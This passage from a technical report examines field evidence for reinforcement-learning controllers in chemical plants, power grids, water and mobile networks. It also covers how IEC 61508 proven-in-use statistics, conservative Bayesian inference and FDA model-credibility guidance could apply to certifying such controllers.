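Parts of the approach would suit a utility. Google went from prediction to advice to direct control over about four years, and narrowed the permitted range when people stopped approving each action. A utility could do the same with a voltage controller, keep its conventional controller as the fallback, and measure energy losses on alternate days.

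But this approach depends on having time to notice a mistake. Suppose a cooling loop holds 200 cubic metres of water and absorbs 2 MW of heat. If all cooling stops, the water warms by only about 0.7°C in five minutes, which is one controller cycle. Air on a server floor can heat up much faster if the fans stop. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. A controller on Google's cycle might not have acted at all in that time, and a person watching it would have had no chance to take over.

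Google also owned the cooling plant and the servers that depended on it. Gao reports that during one electrical upgrade, Google rerouted about 40 percent of a site's server traffic for several days. A grid operator cannot send a city's demand elsewhere while it repairs a controller's mistake. Cooling plants also often have spare chillers and pumps. A failure at one cooling plant does not change the water temperature in the next building, whereas power plants on a synchronized grid share the same frequency.

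Energy savings also don't measure the risk of rare failures. The AI controller was in charge for at most about 45 days in each Trane trial. Even if no serious failure occurred in that time, the 3/N rule would exclude only failure rates above about one in 15 days.

Pump scheduling in a water network is more like data center cooling than emergency control on a grid is. Tanks hold a reserve, pumps already have simple start and stop rules to fall back on, and a utility can meter the electricity they use. The utility could alternate two controllers, as the Trane trials did, but water levels carry over from one day to the next. If one controller left the tanks nearly empty at midnight, its electricity costs would look low because the cost of refilling them would count against the other controller. The utility would need to correct for the change in stored water.

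## Learned controllers in grids, water systems and process plants

Outside data centers, developers use "deployed" for very different arrangements. Some controllers run in closed loop, while others only advise operators. Forecasting tools predict quantities such as tomorrow's demand, and a wrong forecast does not by itself move a valve. Showing that one of these works provides little evidence about the others.

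### A distillation column in Japan

The clearest closed-loop case comes from a chemical plant. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point: heat at the bottom boils the mixture, and the lighter components rise and condense near the top. Opening one valve changes levels, temperatures and purity together, after delays. Most industrial loops use PID control, which sets the valve to

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt,

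where e is the difference between one measurement and its target. This works less well when several quantities interact.

The control systems maker Yokogawa (2022) and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run a column at a JSR plant for 35 days. Staff had operated the valves by hand because neither PID nor more advanced conventional methods could handle the task. According to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, the test ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022 and lasted 840 hours, so the controller ran around the clock. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the project began in 2020, when a Yokogawa manager looked for a plant to try the algorithm on. Japan's industry ministry subsidized the work.

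ENEOS Materials, which took over that part of JSR, agreed to adopt the controller officially in March 2023. By then the controller had run the column for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). That is much better evidence than the 35 days, which were all in winter, because outdoor temperature affects how much heat a column loses. The plant could also fall back on the people who used to operate the valves.

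Yokogawa concluded from the first test that reinforcement learning "can be safely applied in an actual plant". The test supports that conclusion only for one column, whose staff knew it well. The vendor and its customer reported the results themselves. They compared the learned controller with manual operation, so the trial doesn't show how the controller would perform against a good automatic one.

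### Voltage control in Jiangsu

The best-documented grid case comes from the Chinese province of Jiangsu, where developers installed a version of their method, Grid Mind, in the control center of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* (2020) describes earlier tests of a previous version on a simulated 200-bus system. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports results for the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang. That grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants.

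Every five minutes, the software read a snapshot of the grid and chose a voltage setting for each plant. The goals were to keep voltages between 97 and 107 percent of nominal, avoid overloading lines and reduce losses by at least half a percent. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The software found valid settings for 99.41 percent of them and cut losses by 3.6 percent on average. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltages outside the limits, it fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five.

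These figures come from a power flow program, which computed what the grid would have done with the new settings. Diao and colleagues call their results "numerical simulations" and say that a closed-loop pilot, which would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, was still under way. The 3.6 percent saving was therefore calculated rather than measured. The inputs were real and current, which is an advance over invented test cases, but the trial was close to shadow mode. A steady power flow also leaves out effects such as oscillations or the trip of a solar plant, so the trial did not test them.

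The period contained about 12,100 five-minute intervals, so the snapshots cover only 60 percent of it. The team trained only on snapshots for which the power flow program found a solution. If the team applied the same filter to the whole set, the grid may have been in an unusual state during some of the missing intervals, though bad data could also explain the gaps.

The separate test on held-out data is weaker still. The paper appears to say that the team added two more copies of every snapshot, shuffled them all and set aside 20 percent for testing. If so, about 96 percent of the test snapshots had an exact duplicate in the training data.

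The scoring rule could also favor a controller that leaves a small voltage violation in place over one that corrects it. As printed, the rule deducts 100 points if the voltages are within limits but losses rise by 2 percent or more, and less than one point if a single voltage is slightly too high. The results suggest that controllers seldom left violations in place in Zhangjiagang, where nearly all violations disappeared, but the problem might matter more on a grid where corrections increase losses more.

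### How hard the voltage task was

A success rate above 99 percent is hard to judge without knowing how well a crude method would do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), members of the same group, supplied a comparison in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*. They used 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu, each with a violation to correct, and kept 1,000 for testing.

| Method | Unsolved test cases | Average attempts per case |
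|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, best single action | 22 | 1 |
| Network trained to copy successful random settings | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing in the simulator solved more cases than either trained network, in about twelve attempts on average, so most of the cases were evidently easy. The networks were faster, which could be useful in an emergency, but speed matters less when the controller has five minutes to decide. On the test set, the copying network and the reinforcement learning network differed by only one case in a thousand, although the paper says that the copying network performs better.

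### Later voltage controllers

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar prototype in a provincial control center in East China. The prototype corrected every voltage violation in its test snapshots in at most two steps. A second controller, which adjusted 150 generators, brought the flow on five heavily used transmission corridors below 90 percent of their limits in at most three steps. The developers used the control center's own power flow software both to train the controllers and to check their performance. The province's conventional voltage control system kept running throughout, and the paper presents the learned actions as an addition to it. A power flow calculation is supposed to check each action before anyone carries it out, which protects against a bad action from the controller but not against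 an error in the grid model.

A different voltage controller has been in operation since 16 May 2023. According to *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (2026), a paper for the engineering association CIGRE, its developers first computed the best settings for generators, transformer taps and reactive-power equipment over a year of historical grid data. They then trained AI models to reproduce those settings from live measurements. The paper reports that operators can achieve optimal voltage control "with the assistance of AI". The controller has been in service for three years, longer than any of the Chinese prototypes, but because operators remain in the loop, its record is mainly evidence about a tool that helps them. Since the models learned from one year of data, a new power plant or line could make their settings outdated.

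Di Shi, who worked on the Jiangsu controller, later studied the same kind of method with engineers at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. Five years after the installation in Jiangsu, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* that the method's real-world application "remains underexplored". They focus on the accuracy of the grid model and on changes in which lines are in service.

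### Water supply and wastewater

Water utilities have given learning a more limited role. Some waterworks use a learned model to forecast demand from past consumption, and a conventional planner then sets the flow from the treatment plant. The flow changes less abruptly than under rules based on tank levels. The Fugu video controller also combines a learned predictor with a conventional planner.

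Aeration is the obvious target for learned control in wastewater treatment. Blowers push air into tanks where bacteria convert ammonia to nitrate, and they often use more electricity than anything else at the plant. Too little air leaves ammonia in the discharged water, while too much wastes power. Researchers often compare aeration controllers on a standard simulated plant, the Benchmark Simulation Model, using prepared input files for dry, rainy and stormy weather. The shared test conditions make their results comparable, but in a real plant sensors foul and bacteria respond to whatever arrives through the sewer.

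Field trials also take longer here than at a cooling plant. The bacterial population adjusts over roughly the time sludge stays in the system, perhaps 15 days. If the adjustment is exponential, only 1 − e^(−7/15), or 37 percent, of a new controller's effect on the population appears in the first week. A controller that slowly starves the bacteria of oxygen could save energy for a week before the ammonia rises. Alternating two controllers daily would hide the problem, because both would act on the same bacteria.

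### Mobile networks

Mobile operators have explicitly provided for learned controllers in their networks. O-RAN is a set of specifications that lets operators combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. Lu and colleagues describe its two levels of control applications. rApps set long-term policy, such as when cells may switch off to save energy, while xApps make decisions in less than a second, such as which cell should serve a phone.

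The O-RAN Alliance's guidance on machine learning rules out deploying an untrained model and recommends some offline training first, even for reinforcement learning. This prevents a controller from starting out by trying random actions on a network serving customers. But offline training can use old logs or a simulator, and meeting this condition does not show that either resembles the network where the model will run.

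Lu and colleagues also warn that independently developed applications may conflict when they act on the same equipment. One might move phones off a cell so that the cell can be switched off, while another sends phones there because it has spare capacity. Each could pass its own test, like the three voltage controllers that were stable alone but unstable together. The survey discusses certification through Open Testing and Integration Centres, which are laboratories for O-RAN products. A useful certificate for a learned xApp would have to cover the applications running beside it.

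A bad decision in a mobile network usually causes some dropped calls or slow connections, and the operator can return to the previous software within minutes. Mobile operators can therefore run trials that would be too risky on a transmission grid, but the results provide little evidence about controllers whose mistakes can't be undone.

### Emergency control that has stayed in simulation

A US project called HADREC was meant for the first seconds after a fault, unlike any of the grid controllers described so far. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led it with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. To explain the need, PNNL (2019) cites a 2011 blackout in the US Southwest that affected about 2.7 million customers and unfolded over 11 minutes, too fast for the operators to stop it.

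One of the project's tasks was to disconnect customers when the voltage stays low after a fault. On a hot day, a brief voltage dip can stall thousands of air conditioner motors. The stalled motors draw several times their normal current, which keeps the voltage down and may cause further trips. Conventional relays disconnect fixed blocks of customers at fixed voltages. A learned controller could adapt the amount and place to the situation, with a score such as

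r = −c₁ Σ max(0, V* − Vᵢ) − c₂ ΔP,

where V* is the lowest acceptable voltage, Vᵢ the voltage at bus i and ΔP the load disconnected in that step. The weights c₁ and c₂ determine how much load the controller will cut to restore the voltage sooner.

The team planned to move from a 300-bus test network in 2020 to a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid in 2021 and a model of about 20,000 buses, the size of the western grid, in 2022. Testing on a larger network shows that the method can handle more equipment, but the result still depends on how many motors stall and when they disconnect, which engineers know poorly. The project described its product as decision support for operators. An operator might have had time to approve its advice during the 2011 Southwest blackout, but hardly during the Iberian collapse, which took 90 seconds.

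### What ERCOT and PJM use AI for

The large US grid operators describe much less ambitious uses. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two kinds of current use in Texas, though it says the second is still in development. The first forecasts the charge of the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, up to a week ahead. The second looks for errors behind unusual market prices, because some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. The document lists faster grid optimization and advice to operators in emergencies only as potential uses. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because people find AI decisions hard to interpret, and it describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

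PJM, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., has been unusually open about projects it dropped. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids very well in tests, but PJM abandoned it because nobody had time to maintain it. Another program was meant to identify from outage tickets when new equipment was about to go live, but the data needed too much preparation, and PJM left the decision to people.

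PJM came closest to control with a method for choosing which customers to disconnect. During a storm in 2022, 16 transmission lines or other facilities were out at once, but PJM's existing tools were designed for one problem at a time. The new method computed how much load to cut and used machine learning to propose which local circuits to disconnect. It passed its tests, but PJM's staff said an operator would still have to verify each plan. These accounts date from 2024 and 2025, so either organization may have gone further since.

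### Selective reporting and untested emergencies

| System | Role of the learned software | Field record | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | Closed-loop control | 35 days, then almost a year | Vendor and customer |
| Jiangsu voltage control | Proposed settings, with computed effects | Six weeks of live snapshots | Developers and the utility |
| CIGRE voltage control | Assistance to operators | In operation since May 2023 | Its developers |
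| HADREC | Emergency actions | Simulation only | The project team |

The closer a task comes to emergency control of a shared grid, the less field evidence there is. This is largely because operators are cautious and have good reason to start where mistakes do little harm. But it also means that evidence from the easier tasks does not add up to evidence for the hardest one.

The published record probably also overstates how well the technology works. Suppose half of 20 trials fail. If developers publish all ten successes but only one of the ten failures, the apparent success rate is 91 percent. PJM's paper is valuable partly because it includes the failures, several of which had nothing to do with the quality of the algorithm. A certifier could reduce this bias by having developers register each trial and its measure of success before the trial starts.

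None of these reports shows a learned controller acting on a grid through a major disturbance. Manual control, the fallback, is also least tested in those conditions. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, say that control room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions, and that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. An operator who takes over from a failed controller during a blackout might be doing the task for the first time outside a training simulator, which has its own model errors.

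## Operating experience as evidence: the proven-in-use argument

Makers of conventional control equipment have long used service records to argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that it has run long enough in comparable service without dangerous failure to show that it is sufficiently reliable. Whether this argument works for a learned controller depends on how many operating hours the argument requires and which hours count as evidence.

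### Safety integrity levels

The usual framework for the argument is IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and the current edition dates from 2010. It deals with safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Designers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how reliable it has to be. The level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour for a function that runs all the time, or the probability of failure on demand (failing when needed) for one that acts only in emergencies.

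| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) is the source of the hours and demands, which give 95 percent confidence that a function meets the less strict end of its band.

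Software developers rarely reach a level by measuring a failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard assigns levels to software without requiring anyone to demonstrate the corresponding reliability. It recommends development methods instead, and many of these assume that one engineer wrote the rules and another can review them. The standard offers three routes for existing software, one of which is proven in use. That route is attractive for a learned controller because an assessor can count operating hours without understanding the network's weights.

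### The rule of three

The hours in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random with a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT).

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if a controller has run for T hours without a dangerous failure, either its failure rate is below 3/T or the failure-free run had at most a 5 percent chance of happening. Engineers describe this as 95 percent confidence that λ is below 3/T.

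Showing that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years on one unit or 3.4 years on 100 units. The learned controller on the Japanese distillation column had run for almost a year, or roughly 8,000 hours, when its owner adopted it. Even if it had no dangerous failures in that time, the rule excludes only rates above about one failure every four months.

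For a function that acts on demand, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on each demand. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent takes 299 demands in a row without a failure. An emergency controller that has to act twice a year would need about 150 years to reach that number.

A single failure raises the required operating time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. A good controller can also miss the target by bad luck. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. Even if its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is only 74 percent.

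### Which hours count

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from an industry group, calls the requirements "very demanding". The plant owner needs recorded operating hours, a history of firmware versions and evidence that the earlier application is clearly comparable. The owner also needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A supplier can help with the assessment, but the owner remains responsible for it.

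The IEC's technical specification *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) added rules for software. It allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and notes that such claims may be difficult to make for software with analogue inputs. A grid controller's main inputs, voltages and currents, are analogue, so it may never receive exactly the same readings twice.

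An older edition of the standard, IEC (2000), gave rough minimums for field experience: an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service. It also warned that some functions may go untested in all that time. If no hardware breaks, for example, the service record cannot show that a self-test routine detects broken hardware. Similarly, 100,000 operating hours without a grid emergency do not test a learned controller's response to one.

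The 3/T limit on the failure rate also assumes that the owner detects every failure. If the owner detects only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(dT), so missing half the failures doubles the hours required. A good fallback can hide failures of the learned controller, because customers notice nothing if the fallback takes over before a voltage limit is breached. Hours in shadow mode are even weaker evidence, because nobody can observe what an unexecuted action would have done to the grid.

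Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, three times the number in the table. They reject the calculation because each run of the operating system, from start-up to shutdown, was a long and probably unique sequence of inputs, and the client cannot show that future runs will resemble past ones. The calculation also requires software whose output depends only on its current input, or that returns to a known state between uses. A frozen neural network without memory may meet this requirement better than an operating system, because it computes its settings from the latest readings alone.

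### Limits of testing for very high reliability

In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how quickly the required hours become impossible to accumulate. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level of reliability that designers want for flight controls. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a test that runs until the first failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units.

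Extrapolating from past improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to the increasing time between failures as developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted line reached their target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A vendor who cites steadily falling failure rates over successive versions of a learned controller is making a similar extrapolation, with the added problem that retraining can introduce new faults.

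Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior distribution, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and update it with evidence. If every rate seemed equally likely, the chance that a system with T failure-free hours will survive another t hours is

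T / (T + t).

A controller that has run for one year without failure thus has an even chance of running for another. For 99 percent confidence that it will run without failure for the next ten years, it would need 990 years of failure-free operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

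These limits are decisive for aircraft, but a voltage controller with reliable protection around it may not need ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli call failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate", and SIL 1 and much of SIL 2 lie in or near that range. A fleet of 100 units could collect the 300,000 operating hours needed for SIL 1 in about four months, if those hours meet the other conditions.

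### Combining hours with prior evidence

The rule of three uses only a system's operating record. Bayesian inference can also use what else an assessor knows, such as the quality of the design and the results of earlier tests, but it needs a complete prior distribution, and few experts can honestly supply one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from a simpler statement, an expert's claim and their confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference takes one or two such statements and uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites work that uses the method to calculate the smallest probability that a system's next m executions will succeed, given evidence of high reliability and n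 successes so far.

For example, suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a controller's dangerous failure rate is at most a = 10⁻⁷ per hour, and wants to show that it is at most b = 10⁻⁶. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly a if the assessor is right and just above b if the assessor is wrong. After T failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θe^(−aT) / [θe^(−aT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)].

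With θ = 90 percent, this reaches 95 percent after about 830,000 hours, a little over a quarter of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. With θ = 50 percent, it takes 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the rule requires.

The reduction in operating hours is only as justified as the evidence for θ. For simple protection software, that evidence might be a mathematical proof or a thorough code review, but for a learned controller it would come largely from simulation. The method is conservative about everything except θ, and an assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence needs no operating hours. A certifier should therefore ask for the reasons behind θ before looking at the hours.

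### Retraining

A proven-in-use claim applies to one version, and some learned controllers change every day. In DeepMind's trials with Trane, the team retrained the networks daily, so each version could collect at most 24 hours of operation per site. Collecting 3 million hours on a single version would have required 125,000 sites.

When conventional software fails a test, a common practice is to fix the fault and restart the count of successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that this can be too lenient. They recommend keeping the old successes and the failure in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing.

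Suppose an assessor wants a 95 percent chance that an emergency controller will handle its next ten demands, and starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. If the controller has never failed, 189 successful demands are enough. After a failure on the hundredth demand, the controller needs 189 more successes if the assessor restarts the count from zero, but 285 more, for a total of 385 demands, if the assessor keeps the earlier record.

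Even the stricter rule assumes that the fix did not make the software worse. This is often reasonable when a programmer corrects one line, but retraining can shift every weight in a network, including those that produced correct behaviour in emergencies. Operating hours logged before retraining are therefore weak evidence about the new version unless someone shows that both versions act alike in the conditions that matter. A cautious assessor would restart the count of hours after retraining but still take the earlier version's failures into account, since the same training method may produce them again.

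Operators can avoid most of this by freezing the controller. The frozen copy of Fugu, the video-streaming controller, performed nearly as well after almost three years as the copy retrained daily. A utility could run a frozen version, accumulate operating hours, and replace it only when the expected improvement justifies losing that record.

### A hundred copies of one model

Copies of one neural network all contain the same faults, unlike old-fashioned relays, which wear out separately. Pooling the copies' operating hours is still valid if each copy encounters independent conditions. For a fault that depends on local circumstances, such as an unusual transformer, 100 sites provide nearly 100 times as much evidence as one.

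For a fault that depends on the state of the whole grid, many units running at the same time provide hardly more evidence than one. Suppose 100 units have run for 3.4 years, or about 3 million hours in total, without a dangerous failure. They all experienced the same frequency swings and heat waves, so their record of grid conditions covers only 3.4 years. By the rule of three, a grid-wide condition that makes all 100 fail could still occur up to 0.88 times a year. It would also do far more damage than 100 separate failures, because operators would lose every unit at once. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 is due to add requirements on such common cause failures.

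Successive hours on one unit are not independent either. A grid at 3:05 is usually much like the same grid at 3:00, so twelve decisions in an hour are closer to one test than to twelve. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure probability can be very likely to pass a long test if the test keeps repeating similar inputs. The paper extends conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can state how much they doubt independence. The more they doubt it, the weaker the claim they can make from the same failure-free record. The paper applies this method to a protection system at a nuclear power plant.

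### A grid that changes

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future service must follow the same distribution as those in the operating record, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the record. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there repeatedly, even though the inputs otherwise match.

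Power grids change far more than that. Suppose a new data center creates a kind of voltage swing that is present in 0.1 percent of hours and appears nowhere in the controller's record. If the controller fails dangerously once in every ten such hours, its overall rate is

0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per hour,

a hundred times the limit for SIL 2. Millions of clean hours from before the data center opened would not have revealed this.

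Taken literally, the requirement for identical inputs would disqualify almost any controller on a public grid, including conventional ones that engineers trust. Engineers can justify some trust in a conventional rule by reading it and working out how it responds to a new condition, but this is much harder with a neural network. A workable compromise is to record operating conditions along with the hours, namely demand, voltages, lines in service and the share of generation from inverters. An assessor can then count only the hours when conditions resembled those on the present grid, and restrict the controller or hand over to the fallback in conditions with too few recorded hours.

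### AI in the functional-safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. Its software part mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against using it at SIL 2 and above. The standard contains no method for assessing a neural network that carries out a safety function.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, fills part of the gap. It describes the risks and available methods for three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes: existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A small linear model might belong in class I, while a large neural network is more likely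 to belong in class II or III. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements for products to meet.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. Part 1 covers requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The series was still in development in 2026. According to ISO/IEC records, the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

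IEC registered the final draft of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition on 1 June 2026, and the final votes on Part 1 and Part 7 close on 13 November. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. Part 7 will include a revised annex on proven in use, with new explanations and examples. Ladkin and Littlewood called the existing annex sparse and sometimes misleading.

The new edition will mostly refer readers to other documents for AI. The summary of Part 1 states that the scope now clarifies the position of AI, but that the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis. In a draft that the British standards body BSI opened for comment in 2025, the standard applies to class I on its own and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. If the final wording stays the same, a developer of a class II controller will need both documents, and a class III controller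 will not be certifiable under either.

Guarding a learned controller with a conventional safety function may be the most practical of the three uses. Suppose the goal is less than one harmful event per 10 million hours. The combination meets this goal if the controller causes a dangerous situation less than once in 100,000 hours and a simple relay misses fewer than 1 percent of those situations. The controller must then run for 300,000 hours without causing a dangerous situation, instead of 30 million. The relay must work on about 300 demands without a failure, which a technician can create on a test bench by feeding it false voltages. Retraining the controller would not invalidate the relay's test record, as long as the new version does not create kinds of situations that the relay never faced.

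The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. If both read the same broken voltage sensor, one fault disables both. A local relay also cannot detect when an action that is harmless at its own substation destabilizes the region.

### Counting simulated hours

A simulator could supply 3 million hours of operation in about six weeks on one computer, assuming the controller acts every five minutes and each of the resulting 36 million decisions takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for slow systems, but they warn that these systems usually need more computing per decision and that someone has to judge whether each output was correct.

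Testing with artificial inputs is also established practice. The 2000 edition of IEC 61508 lists "statistical testing", in which testers draw inputs from the distribution they expect in service. This works well for a relay, because its specification defines exactly when it should trip. But whether a voltage controller's action is dangerous depends on how the grid responds, and in a simulated hour the simulator computes that response.

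Like extra test runs, extra simulated hours contain no information about λₘ, the rate of dangerous failures that the simulator misses. To give simulated hours full weight, an assessor has to assume that the simulator misses almost no dangerous failures under the conditions the controller will create and the actions it will take. Testing this assumption directly would take longer than field-testing the controller. Suppose the allowed rate is one dangerous failure per million hours, and half of it is allotted to λₘ. Showing that λₘ is below 0.5 per million hours then takes 6 million hours of comparing the simulator with the real system while the controller acts, whereas a direct field test of the controller would take 3 million.

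A sounder use of simulation is to support θ, the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the assessor is 80 percent sure that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, and gives the controller no credit if it does not. Then θ cannot exceed 80 percent, and the controller still needs about 1.7 million failure-free hours of real operation, however many hours it has completed in simulation. Raising confidence in the simulator to 90 percent, perhaps through accurate predictions of disturbances that its developers had not seen, could reduce that requirement by about 900,000 hours.

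## How medicine, aerospace and nuclear regulators accept simulation

An assessor needs reasons to trust a simulator before giving a controller credit for passing tests in it. Regulators in other industries have long faced this problem because some of their questions are too dangerous to settle by experiment, such as whether the fuel in a working power reactor would overheat if the main coolant pipe broke. Several of these industries have therefore written down what a developer must show about a model before its results count in a safety decision.

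### Nine steps for medical devices

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device may go on sale, built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explains the guidance in slides of the same title. It has nine steps:

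1. State the question of interest. It has to be about the real world and fairly narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a developer can ask whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
2. State the context of use: what the model computes, and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Rate the model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.
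4. Choose the evidence to collect about the model.
5. Set a target for how rigorous each piece of evidence should be, based on the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, and preferably show FDA the plan.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results support using the model for this question.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

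Model risk combines influence (how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence) and consequence (the harm a wrong decision could do). The developer reads the risk off a chart with influence on one axis and consequence on the other. In FDA's transcript of a 2024 webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan stresses that consequence doesn't depend on the model. Improving the simulator therefore doesn't lower the risk rating, but adding animal or patient data does, because the decision then depends less on the simulator.

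The guidance lists eight categories of evidence, including tests for software bugs, calibration results, and comparisons with data from bench tests, patients or whole populations. FDA recommends that every submission cover software bugs, numerical error and how well the model reproduces real-world data. Each target in step 5 is a level on a scale. For the number of samples in a bench test, the levels are one, several and a statistically relevant number, and a medium-risk model might need only several.

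Neither document converts the evidence into a score. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, said in the webinar that the final judgement is a justification exercise and "somewhat subjective sometimes". A participant asked whether a developer could get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulation alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team, replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", and that combining simulated and clinical data would be easier.

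The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes purely machine-learning models. By analogy, it would suit a physics-based grid simulator used to test a learned controller, but not a learned grid model such as GridFM. For models that combine the two approaches, FDA advises developers to separate the parts as far as possible and assess each with its own methods. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI models that support decisions about drugs, but not devices.

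### A simulator in place of animal trials

The closest precedent for certifying an infrastructure controller by simulation is the artificial pancreas, which doses insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, for people with type 1 diabetes, who produce little or none. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, a drop in blood sugar that can make a person lose consciousness. As on a power grid, the controller works in closed loop and a bad action can do serious harm.

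In 2008, FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of such controllers. Kovatchev and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe its three parts: a set of virtual patients, a model of the errors of three commercial glucose sensors, and a model of two insulin pumps. A textbook simplification of a virtual patient is

dG/dt = −(p + X)G + pG₀ + R/V.

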